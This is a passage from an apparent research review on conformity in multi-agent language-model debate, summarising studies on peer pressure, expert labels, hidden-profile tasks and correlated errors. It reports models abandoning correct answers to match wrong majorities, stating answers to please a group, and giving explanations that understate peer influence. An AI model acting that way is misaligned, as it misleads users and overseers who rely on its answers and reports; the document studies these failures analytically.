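The study did not include a condition without peers. In the closest condition, six peers all said they were unsure, and the models still changed 25.3% of their answers on average, from 7.4% for Qwen to 44.3% for Mistral. Six wrong peers raised the average to 63.0%, so unanimity had an effect, but Mistral and Llama would have changed many of those answers anyway.

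### Where the two studies meet

Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite emphasis. The GPT-4o agents saw the answers their copies had actually given, which were usually mixed, while Qu and colleagues' models saw scripted answers that were often unanimous. The GPT-4o agents also wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas Qu and colleagues' models gave only a letter and a confidence score in the main experiment. When Qu and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, harmful revision under six wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%.

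Much of the disagreement disappears in the cases the two designs share. Of the 98 GPT-4o agents that had the correct answer when no peer did, 68.4% switched to a peer's wrong answer. Of the 178 that had a wrong answer no peer shared and at least one correct peer, 60.1% switched to the correct answer. These rates are close to the 62.9% and 51.5% that Qu and colleagues found with unanimous peers. Some of the 178 had only one correct peer among four, so the comparison may understate how readily wrong agents accept correction.

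Once at least one peer shared the agent's answer, the pattern reversed, and wrong agents switched to the correct answer more often than right agents gave it up. The rates were 47.9% and 41.6% with one supporter, and 18.9% and 6.3% with three.

In the GPT-4o groups, only 98 of the 1,466 correct agents had no supporters, while 768 had three. A group of copies of the same model therefore does the most damage on questions where nearly all of them make the same mistake, and a vote without discussion would fail on those questions too.

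Qu and colleagues also counted agents that began and ended wrong, which neither revision rate includes. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of the models that had started with another wrong answer switched to it. These switches don't change individual accuracy, but they can make the group's vote wrong. Three correct agents would win a plurality vote against four agents with four different wrong answers, but would lose if those four agreed on one wrong answer.

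### Making agents resist

Both studies tested prompt changes that might keep agents from yielding too easily, and in both, useful revisions fell along with harmful ones.

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, asking models to reason step by step reduced harmful revisions, but when six peers were correct, it also reduced beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 32.5%. They then tried letting the model review the conversation and change its answer once more. This reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4%, mainly because models went back to their first answers.

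The GPT-4o researchers tested an instruction to change answers only for a concrete reason. They first used the known answers to identify correct agents at high risk of yielding, and the instruction raised that group's accuracy by 14.6 points. A real system has no answer key, so they next selected agents using only information from the blind round, such as how many peers disagreed. Among the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, the instruction reduced harmful adoption by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1 points, with no detectable change in accuracy. Blind-round features predicted fairly well which agents would switch, but only weakly which would switch to a wrong answer.

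A plausible argument can make a peer's wrong answer more persuasive. In another experiment, a single invented peer gave a wrong answer on 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer merely stated it, 78.2% when the peer added general text that said nothing about the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a false argument about it. With the false argument, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus yielded much less often, at 37.2% and 54.4%. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with the false argument than with the general text.

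These rates do not describe ordinary debate, because the cases were unusually difficult. The prompt also presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer, although GPT-4o had given it in only 253 of the 500 cases.

### Does an agent that gives in still hold its first view?

People who go along with a group in public sometimes disagree in private. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested for something similar in language models. They looked at the agent's internal state as it began to write the new answer, because if they had asked the agent, its reply would have been another public statement.

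The experiment used two-hop questions, which combine two facts. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain and then that the capital is Madrid. The word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. The agent answers "Madrid" alone, three scripted peers say "Rome", and the agent answers again. If it says "Rome" while its internal state still represents Spain, it has changed its answer without fully dropping the reasoning behind the first one.

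A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Ni and Zou used a "lens", a formula that turns the numbers from a middle layer into a ranking of the words the model is close to writing. They measured how often the unspoken step ranked in the top 100 of more than 100,000 words, and subtracted how often an unrelated name did. A score of 1 would mean the lens always found the step and never the unrelated name, and a score of 0 would mean it found them equally often.

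They recorded their hypotheses, question types and choice of layers for each of four models before collecting that model's test data. They also ran a version in which the agent could not see its own earlier answer. The table gives the scores for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible (%) | Score | Gave in, own answer hidden (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
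| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still showed a trace of their original reasoning. Llama showed almost none while its own answer was visible, but a trace appeared when Ni and Zou hid that answer. Llama can therefore work out "Spain" again from the question while it writes the majority's answer, so the trace isn't necessarily a memory of its earlier view.

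Hiding an agent's own earlier answer also changed how often it yielded. The smaller Qwen model yielded on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Showing agents their earlier answers in a debate prompt may therefore matter as much as what their peers say.

Ni and Zou do not claim that a trace amounts to a belief, and their other results give good reason for caution:

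- The traces were faint. When the unspoken step had to be among the top ten words instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models.
- A low score proves little. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero for the others, although obeying an order need not change anyone's mind.
- The trace did not always affect the answer. Pushing the internal state towards the original step brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama.
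- An earlier version of the study failed. Ni and Zou had tried to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter directly, but when a coordinator made agents report a different letter, the method found the preferred one in none of 1,000 cases.

The method also covers a narrow range of questions, since the test used only facts that a model already knew, which were 3% to 9% of the main collection. Agents were least likely to change their answers on capital-city questions like the Spanish example, and in three of the models no agent gave in on them. The agents that yielded did so on questions about birthplaces and universities. Ni and Zou also note that part of the apparent conformity in language models arises even when no speaker makes the claim.

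In live debates among three copies of a model, a vote on the internal readings after one exchange was less accurate than a vote on the stated answers. This held for all four models. With Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the vote on readings was 70% accurate and the vote on stated answers was 78% accurate.

In later rounds of the same debates, Qwen3.6-27B's stated accuracy fell to 30% and then recovered only to 44%. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first exchange, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had just given and only two adopted a peer's answer, so the loss of correct answers does not by itself show peer pressure. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop.

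### Agreeing without changing position

On questions of opinion, an agent can also say it agrees with its peers but keep its own answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on politics and society. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each turn, an agent replied to a peer, labelled how much it agreed with that peer, and restated its own answer to the survey question.

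Each turn included an instruction about tone. Agents said they strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group, when told to seek common ground, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test every position. A judge model that could not see these self-reported labels found that they mostly matched the wording of the replies.

Agents changed their chosen option in only about 4% to 5% of the sampled turns in two-agent debates. An agent's option in its last turn matched its first answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

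Agents sometimes conceded. In 55 sampled turns, an agent strongly agreed with a peer who had just argued against it. Every such agent in the GPT-only groups then changed its option, as did 55% of those in the mixed groups. One agent switched after its peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the agent had not considered.

Qian also asked two of the models to rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7, once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length. When the two agents disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's was 6.97 and 6.84. The peer's argument weakened Qwen's support for its own wording, but Qwen kept the same option in most of these turns.

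Stating an answer seems to commit a model to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% before it had answered and 93.0% once its own answer was part of the discussion. This fits Ni and Zou's finding that three of their four models yielded less when they could see what they had said before.

Qian's agents changed far less often than the GPT-4o agents that reconsidered MMLU-Pro questions alone. The GPT-4o agents saw only questions on which the group had disagreed, and their prompt told them to reconsider. Qian's agents had to reply to a peer and restate their position, and they ran on newer models. Qian's questions had no correct answers, so the results don't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions.

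Qian also privately told one agent to oppose its peer's central claim. The peer said it leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Qian suspects that the agents had little to teach one another because they had the same prompt and much the same knowledge, and suggests giving them different information or tools, but did not test this.

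## Who wins the argument: the majority, the most confident agent or the best informed?

Debate is supposed to favour the agent with the best argument, but agents also respond to how many peers disagree with them, how sure those peers sound and what the prompt says about them. Psychologists had already measured the same influences on people, and many tests on models copy Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s.

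### Asch's lines, with people and with models

In Asch's experiments, a participant sat in a group and picked which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others in the group secretly worked for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people went along with the group about 32% of the time, and 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the correct answer. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), a study of people among robots, points out that some later replications failed and that Asch tested few participants, all of them young white male students.

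*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes two reasons people may conform. In informational conformity, they assume others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they go along with the group to avoid the social cost of standing out. Only informational conformity has an obvious counterpart in a language model, because a model has no standing in the group to protect.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts Asch's test for twelve open-weight, image-reading models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. All twelve matched colours. Ten also compared lines and numbers of dots, which the other two could not do reliably even alone. Each question had two lettered options, and the researchers kept only images that a model always got right alone. They then added wrong answers to the prompt, attributed them to other participants, and measured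 how likely the model was to write the wrong letter next.

All the models became more likely to answer wrongly as the list of wrong answers grew. In people, the effect levels off after three or four others give the wrong answer. In most of the models it kept rising, and some eventually chose the wrong option almost every time. Most models also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer than when told it would stay private. Bellina and colleagues compare this to normative conformity. A model could also have learned the pattern from text about people who know that others are watching.

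These models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no conformity in a text-only version of Asch's experiment. Two Llama models followed a unanimous wrong majority in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B began to conform only when the prompt named the experiment. Some models may therefore reproduce a famous result because they recognise it. Lines described in text are probably easier to compare than lines in a picture, which could explain why the Llama models rarely conformed.

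Models can follow a majority even when no answer is correct. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which 50 agents each started with one of two random letters. One at a time, they saw everyone else's letter and chose again, about ten times each. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The majority's influence followed the same magnet equations that Okawa used, and in most models it weakened as the groups grew. More capable models could reach agreement in larger groups.

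### Plausible answers and distant ones

Models are easier to sway when they find a question hard. Bellina and colleagues made their colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, and conformity closely tracked difficulty (a correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B). Across all the models, confidence in the right answer did not predict conformity once the researchers accounted for difficulty.

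Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar limit in six of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence. For a sentence about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good, a model might usually write "delicious" and occasionally "flavourful". They then turned pairs of words into multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often.

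When the model often wrote both its favourite word and the group's word unprompted, one other participant raised the share of answers giving the group's word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. When the model had never written the group's word unprompted, ten participants raised the share by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and by 24 if it was more loosely related, but had no effect if its meaning was very different. Adding participants made a difference up to about five, but going from five to ten changed the average by less than three points.

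All six models conformed. With ten participants and two plausible words, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of these words would be acceptable in the sentence, so the experiment does not show how often these models would abandon a correct answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could still lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

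In debate, the most dangerous majority is one that agrees on a believable mistake, as copies of the same model often do.

### When one peer dissents

A single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants, but allies seem to help models less reliably. In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the listed answers were correct and almost vanished when half were, although an even split leaves no majority to follow. For the GPT-4o agents in the previous section, one correct peer among four helped little, and a second helped much more.

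Soffer and colleagues tested the effect of allies directly, using 12 open-weight models and nine sets of questions that ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to logic problems. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, models switched to it 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled its peers as members of the same group or another one. Some tests identified the groups by arbitrary colours, while others separated AI systems from humans or one family of models from another. The table shows the percentage of answers that models changed to match a wrong majority, averaged over the three kinds of group.

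| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. An ally from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority already had, so a correct outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. Perhaps the contrast made the group labels more prominent in the prompt.

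These differences mostly disappeared when models reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning also halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Debates are therefore more prone to these effects when agents exchange only short answers than when they work through the problem again.

The two studies' results differ on whether models conform more or less to other AI systems. Bellina and colleagues' models conformed less when the prompt called the other participants "chatbots", and more when it called them scientists or judges. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, models conformed to a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when it was made up of AI assistants and 11.8% of the time when it was made up of humans. One important difference is that Soffer and colleagues also told each model that it was itself an AI assistant, like some of the participants. If that shared identity raised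 conformity, a debate prompt that stresses how alike the agents are could do the same.

### Peers with a good or bad record

*Conformity in Large Language Models* was one of the early studies to apply these methods to language models. Its 2024 version came before BenchForm, a widely used benchmark that Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) presented in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. BenchForm uses 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. An agent answers after six scripted peers, and in some tests it first sees five earlier discussions in which the same peers were always right or always wrong.

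The table shows how often five models gave a wrong answer to questions that they had answered correctly alone, in percent.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers who had been right before | Correct peers who had been wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
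| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

A good record made peers more persuasive to four of the five models. For Llama3-70B, the share of its correct answers that it lost rose from 33.9% after one earlier discussion to 44.4% after five. It is sensible for an agent to learn whom to trust, but that trust makes a reliable group's occasional mistakes more damaging.

Weng and colleagues also count the last column as conformity, although it describes something close to the opposite. The peers there gave the correct answer, and the agent abandoned that answer after seeing them fail repeatedly. The agent may have distrusted its peers, or it may have been confused by five discussions full of wrong answers, since long irrelevant text alone made Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents drop correct answers.

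Larger models in the same family usually held out better against wrong peers without a history. Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers and Qwen2-72B lost 28.9%, while the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 lost 61.1% and 14.7%. But Bellina and colleagues found similar conformity in small and large models once the task was hard enough.

Changing the prompt helped some models and harmed others. Llama3-70B dropped 44.4% of its correct answers to agree with previously reliable peers, but only 22.8% when the prompt asked it to double-check. The same request raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0%, because it tended to switch to the majority's answer when it reconsidered. Qwen2-72B's rate also rose, from about 30% to 40%, when one of the six peers disagreed with the rest.

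Telling agents to think independently made both models less likely to follow wrong peers, but also less likely to follow correct ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) treats this as a general trade-off. Step-by-step reasoning can help a model both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones, but only on tasks where the model can derive the right answer itself.

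Agents' explanations of why they changed their answers are a poor guide to peer influence. Weng and colleagues sampled cases in which two models had changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers, and asked the models to explain the changes. Llama3-70B acknowledged its peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Reviewers who exist only in the prompt

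In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested whether more capable models give in to peers they never interact with. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among 500 tokens of random log entries. The prompt always contained a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess.

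In most conditions, the prompt also described a team of named AI reviewers who would check the model's answer. If there were two or more reviewers, the prompt included the claim that they had already agreed on the wrong identifier. No reviewer took part, so the model was responding only to a description of a group.

The background text came from three benchmarks, GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge, but the models never attempted the benchmarks' tasks. The table gives the percentage of identifiers each model found and reported correctly.

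| Model and background text | No reviewers | One reviewer, no stated view | Two reviewers who agree on the wrong answer | Five reviewers who agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
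| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell sharply when two reviewers supposedly agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed them. Five reviewers generally lowered accuracy less than two did, so a larger group was not more persuasive here. Swapping the order of two reviewers' names sometimes changed accuracy, by up to 24 points, but that figure is the largest of many comparisons and probably overstates the usual effect.

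Shehata and Li conclude that the fall comes from social pressure, because the wrong identifier was in every prompt. But the identifier was presented as an unverified guess when there were no reviewers, and as an answer that capable systems had checked and agreed with when there were two. A condition with the identifier labeled as verified, but no mention of reviewers, would have separated the effect of peers from the effect of a stronger claim.

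Some of GPT-5.4's errors also had little to do with adopting the wrong answer. With Multi-Challenge text and one reviewer, its accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, but it answered with the wrong identifier only 7% of the time. In most other failures, it apparently did not complete the task.

Shehata and Li also claim that models often work out the correct identifier and then report the wrong one to please the group. Their evidence is that GPT-5.4, when given SWE-bench text, still cited many of the relevant facts when its final answer was wrong. When given GAIA text, however, it cited almost no relevant facts even when no reviewers were present and every answer was correct, so the amount of reasoning a model writes down doesn't reliably show whether it knew the answer.

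### Agreeable and contrary debaters

Live debates test more directly whether agreeable agents do harm. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran debates among two or three agents using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote eight sets of instructions for roles ranging from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They tried different combinations of these roles, with and without a judge.

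Groups did worst when every debater was highly agreeable. The best groups combined peacemakers with troublemakers, so they kept some disagreement but could still agree. No single setting will suit every task, since high agreement helped Smit and colleagues' debaters on medical questions but hurt them on trick puzzles.

Yao and colleagues also measured what they call disagreement collapse in groups without these special instructions. For questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, they counted how often the debate failed to end with every agent right. In debates without a judge, this happened in 55% to 86% of cases with two agents and 27% to 52% with three. Debates that ended in continued disagreement also counted as failures, so these figures overstate how often a wrong answer won.

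The accuracy results are better than the word "collapse" suggests. Without a judge, pairs usually did slightly worse than their best member alone. But on MMLU-Pro, two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0%, a large gain over the 66.5% that Qwen scored alone, though three debaters also produce many more answers than one agent. On CommonsenseQA, the same trio beat Qwen by only 0.4 points.

Adding a judge made pairs more accurate, and how agreeable the judge was hardly mattered. The judge may help because choosing between two written answers is easier than deciding whether to abandon one's own, or because it adds another attempt at the question.

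### Confident claims and expert labels

The most confident agent can win a debate without having the best evidence. As the previous section described, GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when a false argument came with it. In other experiments, changing how a prompt presented a claim changed how persuasive the claim was, even without any argument.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the effect of a claim from the effect of who makes it. Six small open-weight models were given questions from the same collection as *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Each model answered, saw its own answer again with six inserted lines, and answered again. In one version, the lines read only "The answer is B", with no speaker. Other versions attributed the same answer to numbered people, to named peers who were "fairly sure", or to a panel of expert professors.

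| Source of the six lines | Correct answers lost when the lines were wrong (%) | Wrong answers fixed when the lines were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| Numbered people | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Named peers who were fairly sure | 66.8 | 63.4 |
| Expert panel | 79.4 | 78.4 |

When the prompt only asked the model to check its answer, the model lost 10.3% of its correct answers. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated claim, and the models did not need a peer to defer to. Giving the speakers labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" made the claim less persuasive than leaving the speakers out.

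An expert label made right and wrong claims more persuasive by similar amounts, so it did not help the model tell which claims were true. The confident wrong claim regularly beat a correct answer already in the prompt, but that answer was the model's own earlier choice, with no argument to support it. The experiment therefore does not show how often a confident wrong argument beats a calm, well-reasoned correct one.

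Wrong answers could sway the models even when they did not come from a person. Those in a retrieved reference overturned 80.4% of correct answers, and those in a corrupted log overturned 67.7%. The rate dropped to 15.2% when the inserted lines named an option that did not exist, so the models were not simply copying whatever letter they saw. Repeating one line several times could persuade the models more than attributing the answer to several different speakers. An agent that reads the same claim in three peers' replies may therefore give it extra weight, even if all three got it from one source.

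Models that gave up a correct answer were usually very confident in the wrong one. In debates where agents state how sure they are, an agent persuaded by a wrong majority may therefore pass the mistake on with high confidence.

Ko, Shin and colleagues argue in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that agents designed to mislead can exploit many of the same weaknesses.

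### The agent that holds the decisive fact

The best-informed member of a group may be neither in the majority nor the most confident. Qian suggested that debaters would have more to teach one another if each had different information. Psychologists test this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and only individual members know the facts that favour the right one.

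Suppose four agents must choose between two houses. All four know that the first house is cheaper, larger and closer to the station. Only one has read the survey showing that the first house's foundations are sinking. If the agents vote without talking, the first house wins by three votes to one, and adding agents who know only the shared facts would enlarge that majority. The group can choose correctly only if the fourth agent mentions the survey and the others see that sinking foundations outweigh the house's advantages.

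Sample-and-vote works when agents have the same information but make different mistakes. In a hidden-profile task, most agents make the same mistake because they lack the same fact, so voting favors the wrong answer. They can get that fact only by communicating.

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which includes a test of its own models on such tasks. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. For comparison, a single agent made the choice with all the facts.

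The single agent chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. There were two options, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The other models' groups did worse than that because the facts their members shared pointed to the wrong option.

The comparison with the single agent shows that the models could judge the evidence once it was in one place. The groups lost accuracy because of how they exchanged or weighed it. An agent may never mention its private fact, or may mention it and then drop it when the others disagree. If agents mentioned the decisive fact 60% of the time and the others accepted it 60% of those times, the group would succeed in only 36% of cases. The final votes cannot show which failure was more common, and the remedies differ. Agents that keep quiet need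 to be prompted to list their private facts, whereas agents that ignore a lone dissenter need a better way to judge evidence.

Mythos 5 scored much higher, which suggests that more capable models may handle private information better. But the test covered only one company's models, in groups of four. Even the Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points below a single agent given all the facts, so one agent would have been more accurate than any group Anthropic tested, provided the relevant documents fit in its context.

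Groups can also fail to use a member who is better at the task, as Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups did with GPT-4o-mini on MMLU. A private fact should be easier to pass on than greater ability, because an agent can state the fact and sometimes show its source document, but the others still have to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic notes that making agents more trusting would help a lone member with the decisive fact, but would also make the group easier to deceive.

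## What is agreement worth before and after agents talk?

Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so people often trust a group's answer because its agents agree. That agreement can be strong or weak evidence that the answer is correct, depending on how the agents reached it. Without changing a group's accuracy, discussion can remove the disagreement that would have pointed to its mistakes.

### Three agents and a yes-or-no question

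Suppose three isolated agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the questions, and all three are wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%. They agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong 1.5% of the time (0.8 / 52). On the other 48% they split two to one. The majority is wrong on a fifth of these splits, which is 9.6% of all questions, so a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time.

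Now suppose the agents talk, and on every split question the lone agent gives in. The group's answers are the same as the vote's, so the group is still wrong 10.4% of the time. But the agents now agree on every question, so the answers they agree on are wrong 10.4% of the time, up from 1.5% before they talked.

Before the discussion, a person who checked only the split questions, which are 48% of the total, would find 92% of the group's errors and leave 0.8% of all answers wrong. After the discussion, those questions can no longer be identified, and checking a random 48% would find 48% of the errors and leave 5.4% of answers wrong.

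The example depends heavily on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose instead that all three agents get the same 10% of questions wrong, and that on the other 90% each agent errs independently one time in nine. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time. All three are right on 63.2% of questions and wrong together on 10.1%, so they agree on 73.3%, and when they agree they are wrong 13.8% of the time.

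| | Independent errors (%) | Partly shared errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| All three agree before talking | 52.0 | 73.3 |
| Their agreement is wrong, before talking | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| The majority is wrong on a split question | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| Their agreement is wrong, after talking | 10.4 | 13.1 |

When agents share errors in this way, their agreement is already weak evidence of a correct answer before they talk, so discussion can do little to weaken it further. Splits are even slightly safer than agreement, because a split shows that the agents don't all share the same wrong answer. Checking only the splits would cover 27% of the questions and find 23% of the errors, which is worse than choosing questions at random.

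### Do models that never talk share their mistakes?

Real models seem to lie between the two examples, and closer to the one with shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

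Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistake more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of that pattern, because when the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error.

Models can share wrong answers even more often in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one.

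These figures describe which wrong answers two models choose when both are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so how often two models fail on the same question matters more. Researchers measure this with an error correlation, which is 0 if one model's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 if the two always fail together. In the shared-error example above, the correlation between any two agents is 0.44.

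Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the answer key. Kohli then used the formula that Liu and colleagues used for debaters, in which correlation shrinks the number of voters:

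9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

On this measure, nine judges were worth about two independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6, independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

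All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if the judges had erred independently. Agreement was still a useful sign, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs that split the panel, about four times the rate for unanimous pairs. These split pairs accounted for about 250 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts. In the shared-error example, by contrast, a split was almost no indication of a higher risk of error. If the judges here had discussed the pairs until they all agreed, the splits that marked the riskier labels would have been lost.

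The sentence pairs probably make the judges look worse than they are. Kohli chose a third of them because people disagreed strongly about the label, and on those pairs a "wrong" verdict may just be a minority opinion. But the judges also shared errors on the 179 clear cases, where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label. On these, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six independent ones.

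Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges, which together were worth 1.93 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

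Newer models seem no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on RewardBench, where they must pick the better of two replies. The most capable models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak judges therefore makes a panel's errors more independent, but the weaker judges make more errors, and the most independent panel did not always vote most accurately.

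*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) shows how a weak model can make a vote less accurate. It reanalyses seven models' answers to 555 multiple-choice questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes the seven models equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.3% of the time. The gap is partly due to correlation, but also to the vote counting all models equally when their accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. A vote that weighted each model by its reliability on other questions scored 96.2%.

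The highest error correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the chance of 568 events, their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation must come from the events themselves, because forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 30% chance are off by the same amount if it happens.

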